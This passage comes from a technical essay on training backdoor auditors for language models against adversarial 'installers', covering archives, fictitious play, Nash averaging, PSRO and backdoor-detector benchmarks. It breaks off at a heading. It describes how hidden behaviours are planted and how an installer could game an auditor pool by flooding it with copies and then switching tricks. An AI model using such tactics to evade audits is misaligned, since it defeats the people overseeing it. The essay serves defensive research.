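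Jaśkowski and colleagues found a similar conflict in the board game Othello. They evolved players with five methods, running each method 120 times with a million games per run. One method scored players only against random opponents. The other four had players compete in one or two populations, with or without random opponents as well. In the two-population versions, the second population was scored on how well it distinguished stronger players from weaker ones. The researchers then tested the best players against random opponents and in a tournament among the five methods.

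| Training opponents | Score against random players | Tournament score |
|---|---|---|
| **Random only** | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| **Two populations and random** | 86.4% | 51.3% |
| **One population and random** | 83.6% | 54.9% |
| **One population** | 80.3% | 50.0% |
| **Two populations** | 80.0% | 46.2% |

The method with the highest average against random players came fourth in the tournament. Its players did well against weak and middling opponents but struggled against strong ones, which were rare in the random sample. Adding random opponents improved both kinds of coevolution on both measures. This puzzled Jaśkowski and colleagues, since most random players were too weak to be a challenge. They speculate that the random players may have kept the evolving players from forgetting old skills.

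Jaśkowski and colleagues conclude that nobody can say which measure is more useful without assuming how often each kind of opponent occurs in the real world. In auditing, that distribution is unknown, and attackers can shift it toward whatever the auditor misses. This is a reason to give the worst case more weight than an average over convenient test models.

A clearly stated goal does not ensure steady progress toward it. In *Monotonic Solution Concepts in Coevolution*, Ficici asked whether an algorithm's best solution so far will keep improving over time. The answer depends on the algorithm's solution concept, and the one used by the conventional coevolutionary algorithm does not guarantee such improvement. According to Jaśkowski and colleagues, a guarantee usually requires an archive of candidates that can grow without limit, so practical algorithms go without the guarantee.

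## Archives of past opponents

An auditor that trains only against the current installer can get worse against earlier ones without its score dropping. The simplest remedy is to save the earlier installers and keep testing the auditor against them. Researchers call this collection an *archive* or *hall of fame*.

### The hall of fame and its companions

Rosin and Belew (1997) describe the hall of fame in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*. In an auditing loop, it would work like this:

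1. At the end of each round, save a copy of the best installer and the best auditor.
2. In the next round, test every candidate auditor against the current installers and a random sample of the saved ones.
3. Test every candidate installer against current and saved auditors in the same way.
4. Update both sides according to the combined results, and repeat.

The saved copies never change and leave no offspring, since their only purpose is to test others.

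An archive would have helped in the earlier example with three specialist auditors, where training never reached the generalist A4. Once the archive contains equal numbers of all three installers, each specialist averages 50% against it, and A4 wins with 65%. A4 would still win if the numbers were slightly unequal, but if 60% of the archive were copies of B1, 30% of B2 and 10% of B3, specialist A1 would average 70% and beat A4 again.

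Rosin and Belew combined the hall of fame with two other techniques. The first, *competitive fitness sharing*, is the method that Cartlidge calls resource sharing and used in the coin-toss game. Player i's score is

f(i) = Σ 1/N(j)

where the sum covers every opponent j that i beat, and N(j) is the number of players that beat j. If three auditors catch only installer 1 and a fourth catches only installer 2, the first three get a third of a point each and the fourth gets a full point. An unusual skill can therefore survive even if its owner has few wins.

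The second technique, *shared sampling*, selects a small but varied set of opponents. It starts with the one that won most often in the previous generation. It then adds an opponent that did well where the first did badly, and continues until the set is large enough.

Rosin and Belew tested their techniques on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and Nim. The blog post *methods for competitive co evolution* (2005) quotes their account of Nim. With well-tuned settings, the program found a perfect strategy after about 150 million games. For most of the run the two populations were fairly evenly matched, and the first population spent much of that time on strategies with a wrong opening move. Such a strategy cannot be perfect, but it is hard to beat if most of its other moves are good, so the flaw did not show in the even results.

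Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, evolved networks to play Go on a small board and counted the generations needed to beat an existing program, gnugo. With a hall of fame, shared sampling and fitness sharing, it took 7 generations on average. It took 12 without the hall of fame, 20 without shared sampling and 29 without fitness sharing.

The hall of fame made the smallest difference, but the experiment was not a good test of it. Gnugo was apparently not designed for such small boards, and the networks beat it so early that they had little history to forget. The experiment is better evidence for using opponents that learn. Networks evolved against gnugo alone stopped improving soon after they could beat it, while coevolved networks kept improving and, from about the seventh generation, beat every network in the other group.

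### Fictitious play

Archives are also related to *fictitious play*, a game theory procedure that the mathematician George Brown proposed around 1950. Each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium, though their latest strategies may not.

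The table shows fictitious play in the earlier game between document and conversation methods. At equilibrium, the auditor uses the document method 40% of the time, the installer uses it 50% of the time, and the detection rate is 60%. Both sides start with documents, choose at the same time, and keep their current method if there is a tie. The last two columns give the detection rate against whichever installer is worse for the auditor.

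| Rounds | Auditor's average use of documents | Installer's average use of documents | Worst case, average auditor | Worst case, latest auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 30.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 40% |
| **100** | 43.0% | 42.0% | 58.5% | 40% |
| **1,000** | 40.0% | 52.4% | 60.0% | 30% |
| **10,000** | 39.5% | 49.4% | 59.8% | 40% |

The average auditor gets close to the best possible guarantee of 60%. The latest auditor is always one of the two specialists, so its worst case never rises above 40%, however long the run lasts. It also switches methods less often as the run goes on, and around round 10,000 it uses the conversation method 462 times in a row.

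Drawing opponents at random from the whole archive is much like fictitious play, because a candidate's expected score is its score against the opponent's average past strategy. But training usually finds a somewhat better auditor rather than the best response. It also keeps producing new strategies, while Robinson's convergence theorem applies to a fixed payoff table. Even with a fixed table, convergence can be slow, and the number of rounds needed may grow very quickly with the number of strategies.

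It may therefore be best to deploy a set of auditors from different stages of training and assign each new model to one of them at random. The false-alarm rate would then be the average of the auditors' individual rates. It would be higher if every auditor examined every model, because their false alarms would add up.

An equal mixture of all past auditors would include the weak ones from the first rounds. The experimenter could leave those out, or weight the auditors by their probability in the equilibrium, as in Nash averaging.

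### The newest opponent's share

If the archive gains one opponent per generation and training draws from it uniformly, the newest opponent's share after t generations is 1/t. In generation 100 that share is 1%, and a random sample of ten opponents includes the newest only 10% of the time. Nolfi and Floreano point out that the pressure to counter current opponents therefore keeps weakening.

This could mean that the auditor hardly practices against a new type of backdoor that the installer finds in round 100. The installer has the same problem, since a trick that defeats the latest auditor adds little to its score against the 99 earlier ones. Both sides may then stop producing anything new.

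Miconi and Channon describe this as selection becoming ossified and tailored to the history of one run. They also see a problem with keeping only the last few champions, which may resemble one another. Their own algorithm uses the population as the archive and removes a player after a fixed number of defeats, so older players remain as opponents only as long as they keep winning often enough.

A simpler compromise is to reserve part of each sample for the current installer. If an auditor practices half the time against the current installer and half against the archive, the current installer's share stays at half however long the run lasts. The best split probably depends on how easily the auditor forgets.

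### Two hall-of-fame runs with robots

Nolfi and Floreano tried the hall of fame on their predator and prey robots. The robots had cycled between strategies when they faced the best opponents of the ten preceding generations. Now they faced ten opponents drawn at random from all earlier generations. Everything else stayed the same, including the ten repetitions.

Average performance against opponents from the whole run now rose throughout and ended close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategies as before but kept them for longer, so evolution could refine a strategy instead of starting again from a crude version. In the best repetition, the prey still went through two periods in which they lost to most predators from a few generations earlier.

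The researchers then matched the best robots from these runs against the best from the runs without an archive. The hall-of-fame robots tended to be more general, but their advantage was smaller than expected from the graphs of progress, and results varied widely between repetitions.

In the second experiment the prey had the wide-angle camera, which had already allowed both sides to improve without an archive. Adding a hall of fame made the rise in performance within each run even steeper, particularly for the prey. But in direct matches the hall-of-fame robots did no better than the others and tended to lose to them. (One pairing went the other way, because hall-of-fame predators caught prey from the runs without an archive more easily than they caught hall-of-fame prey.)

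The archive thus produced more historical progress but did not make the robots better against outsiders. An experimenter who tested robots only against their own ancestors would have chosen the wrong training method. Nolfi and Floreano conclude that an archive reduces cycling, but that ordinary coevolution may do better when it can sustain a long arms race on its own. They also suspect that the archive would have been even less useful in longer runs, because the newest opponents would have made up a shrinking share of it.

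### Four methods with the same budget

The most thorough comparison so far is *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, which Stefano Nolfi and Paolo Pagliuca published in January 2025. They again used simulated predators and prey. They made the prey slightly faster, choosing the speed ratio so that neither side would always win. In all four methods, each candidate faced ten opponents at a time.

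- *Archive* is the hall of fame. It saves the best robot of each generation and draws opponents from the whole collection at random.
- *Maxsolve\** limits the archive to 25,000 opponents. When the archive is full, it removes opponents that another member equals or outperforms in every phase of the run.
- *Archive\** evolves ten separate populations on each side, all of which add their best robots to one shared archive. This should make the archive more varied.
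- *Generalist* has no archive. It keeps 80 robots on each side and rejects changes that help only against the opponents used in training.

Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times, with a budget of 75 billion simulation steps per run, including Generalist's extra tests. They then took the best predator and the best prey from the end of each run and matched all 40 predators against all 40 prey. A predator scored between 0 and 1, with a higher score for a faster catch, and the prey's score was 1 minus the predator's.

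| Method | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|
| **Archive** | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| **Maxsolve\*** | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| **Archive\*** | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| **Generalist** | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist did significantly better than each of the other methods on both sides. Archive\* did significantly better than Archive, which supports the idea that variety makes an archive more useful. The difference between Maxsolve\* and Archive was not significant.

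The researchers also divided each run into ten phases and tested robots from each phase against opponents from all the others. With every method, later robots usually did better, even against opponents from phases still to come, which is a sign of global progress. Only Generalist improved in every phase. The other three methods had setbacks, although less often than gains. With Archive and Maxsolve\*, the final robots did steadily better the older their opponents were, but only against opponents from the last four phases.

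Generalist's champions still had weaknesses. Two of its predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey champions from the other methods, but one prey could make another, generally good predator spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth.

Nolfi and Pagliuca did not include ordinary coevolution in their comparison, so the results don't show how much an archive helps compared with having none. Generalist also differed from the other methods in several ways, including its population size and how it chose opponents. Its rejection of narrow gains probably matters, but this experiment does not isolate that effect.

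#### Discarding gains that hold only locally

Generalist uses the familiar machine learning idea of a validation set, which is data kept out of training to check whether an improvement is real. In the 2025 version, a cycle has five steps:

1. Pick 10 of the 80 robots on one side at random and copy them.
2. Choose the 10 opponents that do best against them.
3. Train the copies against those 10 opponents for 20 generations.
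4. Test the trained copies against all 80 opponents, including the 70 they did not train against.
5. Let the best copies replace the worst of the 80 robots, but only where they score higher.

Suppose all the robots on one side win half their matches. After training, one copy wins 80% against the ten training opponents but only 40% against the other 70, so its average is (10 × 80 + 70 × 40)/80 = 45%, and the method discards it. Another copy wins 60% against the training opponents and 52% against the rest. Its average is 53%, so the method keeps it, although it improved much less in training.

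Simione and Nolfi, who introduced the method, chose training opponents by sorting the 80 opponents into ten groups according to which robots did well against them, then taking the strongest from each group. In the final test, a win against a strong opponent counted for more than a win against a weak one. They report that training against varied opponents and giving more credit for beating strong ones both increased the rate of global progress.

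An auditing loop could train an auditor on models from a few installers and accept the update only if it helps across a larger group of installers. That would stop the auditor from replacing a general skill with a trick that works only against the current installer. But the larger group would come from the same run, and the auditor might overfit to it after many updates, so a final test would still need held-out installers.

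### Keeping the archive small

An archive does not need multiple opponents that test the same thing. For example, Nim with one heap of one object and another of three has 144 possible strategies, but merging those that get identical results against every opponent leaves only six for the first player and nine for the second.

Edwin de Jong designed *Maxsolve*, the method behind Maxsolve\*, to keep an archive of limited size. It discards duplicates and replaces the worst members with better newcomers. Another group, working on Othello, used a variation in which a newcomer entered the archive only if it beat every member, and then replaced the oldest. Simione and Nolfi note that this works only if the same two players always produce the same result. An auditor may succeed in one audit of a model and fail in the next, so a newcomer could enter by luck.

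A *Pareto archive* sets a stricter condition for removing auditors. An auditor stays unless another does at least as well against every installer. Such an archive can grow very large, and Cartlidge warns that it also takes a lot of computation and may hardly change.

If two auditors are equally good overall and each installer is equally likely to favor either one, the probability that the second does better against all k installers is 1/2^k, or about one in a thousand for 10 installers and one in a million for 20. With many installers, the archive would therefore remove almost nothing and keep growing. Random variation in audit results makes this worse, because even an inferior auditor will look better against some installer by chance.

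Maxsolve\* reduces the problem by comparing average results over ten phases of the run instead of results against each opponent. An auditing loop could average over types of hidden behavior or training methods, but an average can hide a rare skill. If only one auditor can find a certain backdoor, and that backdoor is one of 50 in its category, finding it will barely change that auditor's average for the category.

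### Random opponents

Random opponents can replace old ones. They need no storage, and because they are new each time, a player can't overfit to a fixed collection. But they never get harder, and the Othello players that trained only against random opponents struggled against strong opponents.

Jaśkowski and colleagues improved coevolution by mixing in random opponents. Each player met 25 evolving opponents and 25 random ones in every generation, with the same total number of games as coevolution alone. The random players helped even though they were weak. The researchers generated 500,000 of them, and none scored as high as 80% against other random players, a level the evolved players typically reached.

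Random Othello players are easy to make, because a player that assigns random values to the squares still makes legal moves. Random training data would probably produce a damaged model with no particular hidden behavior. To make random opponents for an auditor, the experimenter would instead have to draw at random from a list of behaviors, training methods and amounts of data. *AuditBench* is a small version of such a list. Models drawn from it would keep an auditor from forgetting common cases, but they can't include a method that nobody put on the list.

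### What an auditing archive would store

An auditing archive could store the finished models, the installers that made them, or the training data and settings used. No published experiment compares these options.

Finished models take the least compute to reuse because nobody has to train them again. They also allow exact comparisons, since an old auditor and a new one can examine the same model. But an auditor that meets the same model repeatedly during training may learn to recognize it instead of investigating it. Storing a model with 70 billion parameters also takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, although much less if the installer's changes can be saved separately from the base model.

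A saved installer can produce new models in its old style, so recognizing a particular model doesn't help the auditor. Saving installers is closest to Rosin and Belew's hall of fame, in which saved opponents can still play new games. But each new model takes another training run.

Recipes take little space, and the experimenter can apply them to a newer base model when the old one is retired. The same recipe also produces a slightly different model when run with a different random seed. But a recipe can't produce a new behavior in the same style, which an installer might. A practical archive could hold finished models for frequent checks, along with recipes or installers for occasionally making new ones.

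The archive needs the same validity check as the training loop, whatever it stores. If a model in which the hidden behavior failed to take hold enters the archive, every later auditor tested on it will lose points for failing to report a behavior the model doesn't have. The archive also needs clean models, or an auditor could learn to assume that every old model has a hidden behavior.

#### The cost of re-testing

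Suppose the loop adds one model per round and runs 16 audits per model, as *AuditBench* did for each tool. Testing each round's new auditor on the whole archive then takes 16t audits in round t. Over 100 rounds, that adds up to 80,800 audits, about seven times as many as in the whole *AuditBench* study. If every round has several candidate auditors, the total is several times higher.

Testing on ten random models per round reduces the total to about 15,000 audits, but the auditor could forget a skill without anyone noticing for a while. If 5 of 100 archived models require that skill, a random sample of ten will miss all five 58% of the time. Choosing models of different types, as in shared sampling, would make such misses less likely. The experimenter could also run a few audits on every model and repeat them only where the auditor seems to have got worse.

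Some of this testing can also serve as training, since an auditor needs models to practice on anyway. An archived model takes less work to use than a new one because its backdoor is already installed. But the audits used to decide whether to keep an updated auditor are additional work.

Detecting a rise in false alarms also takes many audits. If an update raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, 30 audits of clean models will on average produce 0.3 false alarms before the update and 0.9 after it, far too few to notice the change. With 300 audits, the averages are 3 and 9, a difference that is usually enough to raise suspicion. Those audits should cover many different clean models, since repeated audits of the same few may only repeat the same mistake.

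## Nash averaging

An archive tends to fill with near-copies because an installer that finds a good trick uses it for many rounds. A plain average over the archive then counts that trick many times. *Nash averaging* avoids this by weighting each installer by its probability in a Nash equilibrium.

### How copies distort an average

In the earlier cycle of three auditors and three installers, every auditor averaged 50%. Suppose the archive also contains two extra copies of B1.

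| | B1 | B1 copy | B1 copy | B2 | B3 | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor A1** | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% | 66% | 50% |
| **Auditor A2** | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 34% | 50% |
| **Auditor A3** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

On the plain average, A1 now scores almost twice as high as A2, although no auditor has changed and the archive contains nothing new. An experimenter who kept A1 for this reason would do badly once the installer went back to B3. At equilibrium, the three versions of B1 together get one third of the weight, just as B1 did alone, and every auditor still scores 50%.

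Benchmarks have the same problem. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Nash averaging, gives an invented example in which three AI systems average 86, 85 and 84 points on three tasks. Adding a slightly altered copy of the third task changes the averages to 84, 85 and 88, which reverses the ranking. The Nash averages are all within 0.1 points of 85, with or without the extra task.

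### Elo ratings

Elo ratings, which were designed for chess and now also rank language models, have this flaw and another one. Each player has a single number r, and the predicted probability that player i beats player j is

1/(1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

A lead of 200 points therefore means a 76% chance of winning. In auditing, each audit counts as a match, which the auditor wins by finding the hidden behavior. Without the copies of B1, all three auditors get the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50% chance of winning for every pairing, although the true rates range from 10% to 90%. With the copies, A1 is rated 115 points above every installer, so Elo predicts that A1 will catch B3 66% of the time, but the true rate is 10%.

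This also happens with real players. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to results from eight Go programs, three of which formed a cycle. These three were Zen, a version of AlphaGo that used a network to evaluate positions (the value version), and another that used a network to suggest moves (the policy version).

| Pairing | Actual result | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Value version against policy version** | 70% | 41% |
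| **Policy version against Zen** | 100% | 67% |
| **Zen against value version** | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues gave each program two more numbers, c₁ and c₂, and added c₁(i)c₂(j) − c₂(i)c₁(j) to the rating difference. This term can represent a cycle, and the new predictions (72%, 98% and 55%) favored the right winner in all three pairings. But copies can still distort these extended ratings.

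Elo can fail even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes three players, A, B and C. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

### From a table to a score

Balduzzi and colleagues' method for comparing agents on tasks also works for auditing, with auditors as the agents and installers as the tasks. It starts by splitting each detection rate into four parts:

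D(a, i) = overall mean + skill(a) − difficulty(i) + remainder(a, i)

The earlier table of document and conversation methods shows how this works. The document auditor has detection rates of 90% against the document method and 30% against the conversation method, while the conversation auditor has rates of 40% and 80%.

1. Subtract the overall mean from every entry. The mean is 60, so the document auditor's 90 against the document installer becomes 30.
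2. Average each row to get the auditor's skill. Both auditors have a skill of 0.
3. Average each column and reverse the sign to get the installer's difficulty. This is −5 for the document installer and +5 for the conversation installer.
4. Subtract skill and add difficulty to get the remainder. For the document auditor against the document installer, this is 30 − 0 + (−5) = 25.
5. Find the equilibrium of the whole table, in which one imaginary player chooses weights for the auditors to raise detection and another chooses weights for the installers to lower it.
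6. Score each auditor against the equilibrium mix of installers, and each installer against the equilibrium mix of auditors.

The remainder is +25 where the auditor's method matches the installer's and −25 where it doesn't. Balduzzi and colleagues call the remainder the *cyclic* part of the table, and skill and difficulty together the *transitive* part. If the remainder were zero everywhere, the auditor with the highest skill would be best against every installer, and a plain average would rank the auditors correctly. Here skill is zero for both auditors, so they differ only in the remainder.

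Copies of an installer can make part of a cycle look like skill. In the table with three versions of B1, A1 has a skill of +16 and A2 has −16, though both had zero before. The equilibrium corrects for this because the installers' side gains nothing by putting extra weight on B1, which A1 catches easily.

A table may have several equilibria. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with *maximum entropy*, which spreads the weight as evenly as possible. For example, any split of B1's one-third weight among its three versions gives an equilibrium, and the maximum-entropy one gives each version one ninth.

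Nash averaging was designed to be *invariant to copies*, meaning that an exact copy of an auditor or installer shares the original's weight and leaves all scores unchanged. An experimenter could therefore add every available installer to the pool without first deciding which ones are redundant. Adding weak auditors does no harm either, because an auditor that others outperform against every installer gets no weight.

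Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to published results for 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. Under Nash averaging, the human tied for first place with the best AI agents of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the benchmark had too many games that suited the agents. The tie is less informative than it sounds, because all players with positive weight in an equilibrium must have the same score.

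### When one detector dominates

An auditor that does best against every installer gets all the auditors' weight in the equilibrium. This happens in Liu and Zou's comparison of backdoor detectors. The table shows some of their results for one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on sorting news articles by topic. The columns are types of backdoor, and the entries are AUROC scores (0.5 is chance). The second detector, Chain-of-Scrutiny, prompts the model for its reasoning and checks whether the reasoning supports the answer.

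| | BadNets | AddSent | EP | SOS | Plain average | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Liu and Zou's detector** | 0.942 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.914 | 0.749 |
| **Chain-of-Scrutiny** | 0.521 | 0.487 | 0.630 | 0.480 | 0.530 | 0.480 |

Liu and Zou's detector scores highest in every column, so both averages put it first. At equilibrium, the installer always uses SOS, the backdoor on which this detector does worst. The remainder isn't zero, because the detector's lead varies from column to column, but there is no cycle. Nash averaging adds nothing to the ranking, though it does replace the detector's average score with its worst score.

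The worst case depends on what the installer can choose. Over all 40 combinations of backdoor, data set and language model, the detector's plain average is 0.988 and its Nash average is still 0.749. But this Nash average assumes that the installer chooses the language model. With another model, Mistral-7B, the detector scored 0.996 on the same backdoor and the same news articles. If the customer chooses the model, the experimenter should calculate a separate equilibrium for each model.

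### Training against the equilibrium mix

Equilibrium weights can also determine which opponents an auditor trains against. *A Game-Theoretic Memory Mechanism for Coevolution* (Ficici and Pollack, 2003) proposed *Nash memory*, an archive with one compartment for strategies that currently have positive weight in the equilibrium and another, limited in size, for strategies that used to. When the search produces a strategy that beats the current mix, it is added to the archive and a new equilibrium is calculated from all stored strategies. Strategies that lose their weight move to the second compartment, in case a later opponent makes them useful again.

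The mix is also the run's final result, so nobody has to pick a winner from the last generation. Ficici and Pollack call the archive a ratchet because the quality of the mix moves steadily toward that of an equilibrium strategy. They tested the archive on an intransitive version of the numbers game and compared it with the hall of fame and with a method that admits a newcomer only if it beats every stored champion.

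Nash memory was designed for symmetric games, in which both sides choose from the same strategies. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extended it to games like auditing by giving each side its own archive.

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and others at DeepMind introduced in 2017, use the same idea with reinforcement learning. Each round has three steps:

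1. Fill in the payoff matrix for all the auditors and installers so far.
2. Calculate weights for both sides, for example those of a Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a new auditor against the weighted mix of installers and a new installer against the weighted mix of auditors, then add both to the matrix.

The "oracle" is the training procedure in the third step, which ideally finds a best response. If the weights in the second step are equal, PSRO is much like training against a uniform archive.

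The earlier example of A4, the generalist that detects each of the three installers 65% of the time, shows the difference. Suppose the matrix contains auditors A1 and A3 and installers B1 and B3. With equal weights on B1 and B3, A3 averages 70%, so training would still select A3 over A4. At equilibrium, however, B1 has two thirds of the weight and B3 has one third. A1 and A3 each detect 63.3% of behaviors from this mix, so A4 is now the best response at 65%. Once A4 is in the matrix, it gets all the auditors' weight, and switching to any other installer in the example, including B2, doesn't lower detection.

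If each round of PSRO adds one auditor and one installer, the matrix has 10,000 entries after 100 rounds. At 16 audits per entry, that takes 160,000 audits, about twice as many as testing each new auditor once on the whole archive. The experimenter could run fewer audits by dropping players that have had no weight for a long time, but a new opponent might make one of them useful again.

There is some evidence from neural networks that the approach helps. *Generative adversarial networks* train a generator of fake data against a classifier that tries to recognize fakes. In *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018), Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues trained such networks with the two-sided version of Nash memory. They report that the resulting networks were harder to exploit than networks trained the standard way, and that the generator was less likely to produce only a few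 kinds of output. Nobody appears to have published a similar test with auditors and backdoor installers.

#### Keeping an equilibrium without an archive

Coevolution without an archive can find an equilibrium and then lose it, because mutation keeps altering the equilibrium's strategies. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, calculated how much mutation different methods can tolerate. Their main results concern *strict* equilibria, in which a side that deviates always does worse.

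One of the methods compares two randomly chosen pairs of opponents and copies the better pair. Suppose each side has one equilibrium strategy, and 56% of all possible pairings between the two populations consist of these strategies. If mutation leaves a copied pair unchanged more than 79% of the time, their share of pairings will almost certainly stay above 56% for a period that grows exponentially with population size. If mutation leaves pairs unchanged less often than that, the equilibrium quickly nearly disappears in some games.

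More thorough selection allows more mutation. Another method compares ten candidates by their worst results against ten opponents. In zero-sum games, it can hold a share of 50% even when mutation alters almost half of the copied pairs. Benford and Lehre also proved that, in large enough problems, no method of this type can hold that share if mutation alters more than half. Their experiments on three games with populations of 10,000 agreed with the calculated limits.

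The lesson for an auditing loop is that the size of each change should depend on how well the loop distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. The thresholds don't carry over, because the equilibria in the auditing examples are mostly mixtures of several strategies. A mixed equilibrium is not strict, since either side can shift its weights without immediate loss. Nash memory and PSRO avoid this problem by storing the mixture explicitly.

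### What equilibrium weights can't fix

#### Installers outside the pool

Nash averages depend entirely on which auditors and installers are in the table. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as its data, and that it can't detect differences between tasks if those differences don't affect any of the agents tested. An installer left out of the table gets no weight, however dangerous it is. For example, the table of 40 combinations doesn't include the installer that later defeated Liu and Zou's detector.

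#### Noisy entries

The weights can change abruptly when an entry changes slightly. If A4 detected each installer 51% of the time instead of 65%, it would still get all the auditors' weight, because an equal mix of the three specialists guarantees only 50%. At 49%, it would get none. With 16 audits against each of the three installers, the typical error in A4's average is about 7 points, so chance could easily determine whether A4 gets all the weight or none. Reducing that error to half a point would take about 10,000 audits.

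The guaranteed detection rate is much more stable than the weights, at 51% in one case and 50% in the other. If no entry is off by more than 5 points, a mix's true worst case is at most 5 points below its measured one. An experimenter can therefore trust the guarantee more than claims about which auditors or installers matter most. Recalculating the equilibrium on random resamples of the audits would show how much the weights vary.

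#### Hard but unlikely installers

The equilibrium gives weight to the installers that lower auditors' scores most, whether or not any real attacker resembles them. In the earlier table of auditors X, Y and Z, all the installers' weight goes to installer 3, the hardest for every auditor. The Nash averages are 15% for X, 35% for Y and 50% for Z. But if only 1% of real attackers were like installer 3 and the rest were evenly split between the other two, Y would catch about 80% of all attackers and Z only 57%.

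If one model's hidden behavior never took hold, or no auditor in the pool can find it, its column contains only zeros. The installers' side will put all its weight there, and every auditor will get a Nash average of 0%, which makes the scores useless. Training against that mix would cause the loss of gradient described earlier. Balduzzi and colleagues caution that such an adversarial approach may not be the best way to design a training curriculum. The experimenter should leave out any column of zeros when calculating the weights.

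### More than two players

Nash averaging relies on properties of two-player zero-sum games. All equilibria of such a game guarantee the same result, so the experimenter's choice among them matters less. An auditing loop may lack these properties, for example if the installer also earns a bonus for valid models or if a third player chooses the base model.

In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) studied a three-player game in which one player chooses a prompt and the other two each choose a language model to answer it. The prompt player earns more when one answer is clearly better than the other, so the scores don't sum to zero. Such a game can have many equilibria with different results.

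Choosing among equilibria by maximum entropy lets copies of a strategy affect the result again. The most even mix of two strategies, A and B, gives B half the weight, but if there are nine versions of B, together they get 90%. Liu and colleagues find their equilibrium by following a path from the most even mix, so copies can change which equilibrium they reach. To fix this, they use *affinity entropy*, which measures how similar strategies are in their results and counts exact copies as one.

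They tested it with 17 language models and 500 prompts, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers. They then added up to 500 copies of prompts chosen to make Gemini 1.5 Pro itself look bad. It ranked first before the copies were added. With 250 of them in the pool, its Elo ranking had already dropped considerably, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking based on affinity entropy. Ordinary entropy did not give stable rankings. (Since the judge was also the top-ranked model, Liu and colleagues warn against reading the results as an objective ranking.)

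Liu and colleagues also simulated what happens when developers use ratings as a target. When each new model had to get the highest Elo rating, models specialized in whichever skill was most common in the original prompts. Choosing new prompts by how well they separated the models made this worse. Using equilibrium ratings instead kept both models and prompts varied. An auditing loop that selects on a plain average could lose variety in the same way.

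Even a two-player zero-sum game can have this problem if it has several equilibria. If A4, with its 65% detection rate, joins the three specialists in the table, it gets all the auditors' weight, and any installer mix that keeps each specialist at or below 65% is an equilibrium. With B1, B2 and B3 in the pool, the maximum-entropy equilibrium weights them equally, and A1 scores 50%. With one copy of B1 added, each of the four installers gets a quarter of the weight, and A1 scores 60%. With two copies added, A1 ties with A4 at 65%.

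Balduzzi and colleagues state their invariance theorem without this exception, but their proof shows only that copies don't change the set of equilibria, once the weights of identical players are added together. Copies therefore don't change the score of the best auditors, but they may change the scores of the others. Merging identical columns before calculating the equilibrium prevents this for exact copies.

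### Installers as voters

Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks, often ignores most of the tasks, and can give very different results when the set of agents changes. They propose treating each task as a voter that ranks the agents, and combining the rankings with methods from *social choice theory*, the mathematical study of voting.

The method they favor is called *maximal lotteries*. For each pair of agents, it counts how many more voters prefer one than prefer the other. These margins form a zero-sum game whose equilibrium gives the winner, or a set of winners if the majorities form a cycle. An agent that beats every other agent in a majority vote always wins. Adding copies of an agent does not affect the other agents.

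If each installer counts as one vote for the auditor that catches it more often, Y beats both X and Z by two votes to one, whereas Nash averaging chose Z. Y seems the better choice if the three installers are about equally common, and it would be much better if installer 3 were rare. But votes ignore margins, so detecting 51% instead of 50% earns the same vote as detecting 90% instead of 10%. This discards useful information in auditing, where detection rates are comparable as long as the false-alarm rates are equal.

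Maximal lotteries are designed to give more influence to tasks with several copies. In the example at the start of this section, the three auditors form a cycle when each installer has one vote. With two extra copies of B1, A1 beats A2 by three votes to two and A3 by four to one, and wins outright. Lanctot and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an evaluator can give more votes to tasks that matter more. Liu and colleagues consider it inadequate when anyone can add prompts to the pool.

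For auditing, the choice of weights depends on who controls the pool. In a training loop, the installer creates the columns, so it could fill the pool with copies of B1, wait for the loop to select A1, and then switch to B3. Equilibrium weights are safer for selection there. If an organization wants to know how many hidden behaviors an auditor will catch in practice, and has evidence about how common each kind is, it should use that evidence as its weights.

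## Tests for lasting progress

Experimenters use archives and Nash averaging to steer the loop toward better auditors. The loop's own scores can't show whether this worked, because the opponents keep changing. The usual solution is to save copies of the auditors and installers during the run and match them against each other afterwards.

In this invented example, the experimenter saved the best auditor and the best installer after rounds 10, 20 and 30, and kept some installers from outside the run.

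| | Installer 10 | Installer 20 | Installer 30 | Held-out installers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor 10** | 60% | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| **Auditor 20** | 75% | 60% | 40% | 31% |
| **Auditor 30** | 85% | 80% | 60% | 30% |

Each side improved against the other's earlier versions. Auditor 30 finds 85% of installer 10's behaviors, and installer 30 escapes auditor 10 in 75% of audits. The training scores, which lie on the diagonal, don't show this improvement because detection there is always 60%. The last column shows that the auditors are no better against outsiders. The run therefore produced historical progress without global progress, which a test can reveal only if it includes both earlier opponents and outsiders.

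### Tests within one run

#### CIAO plots

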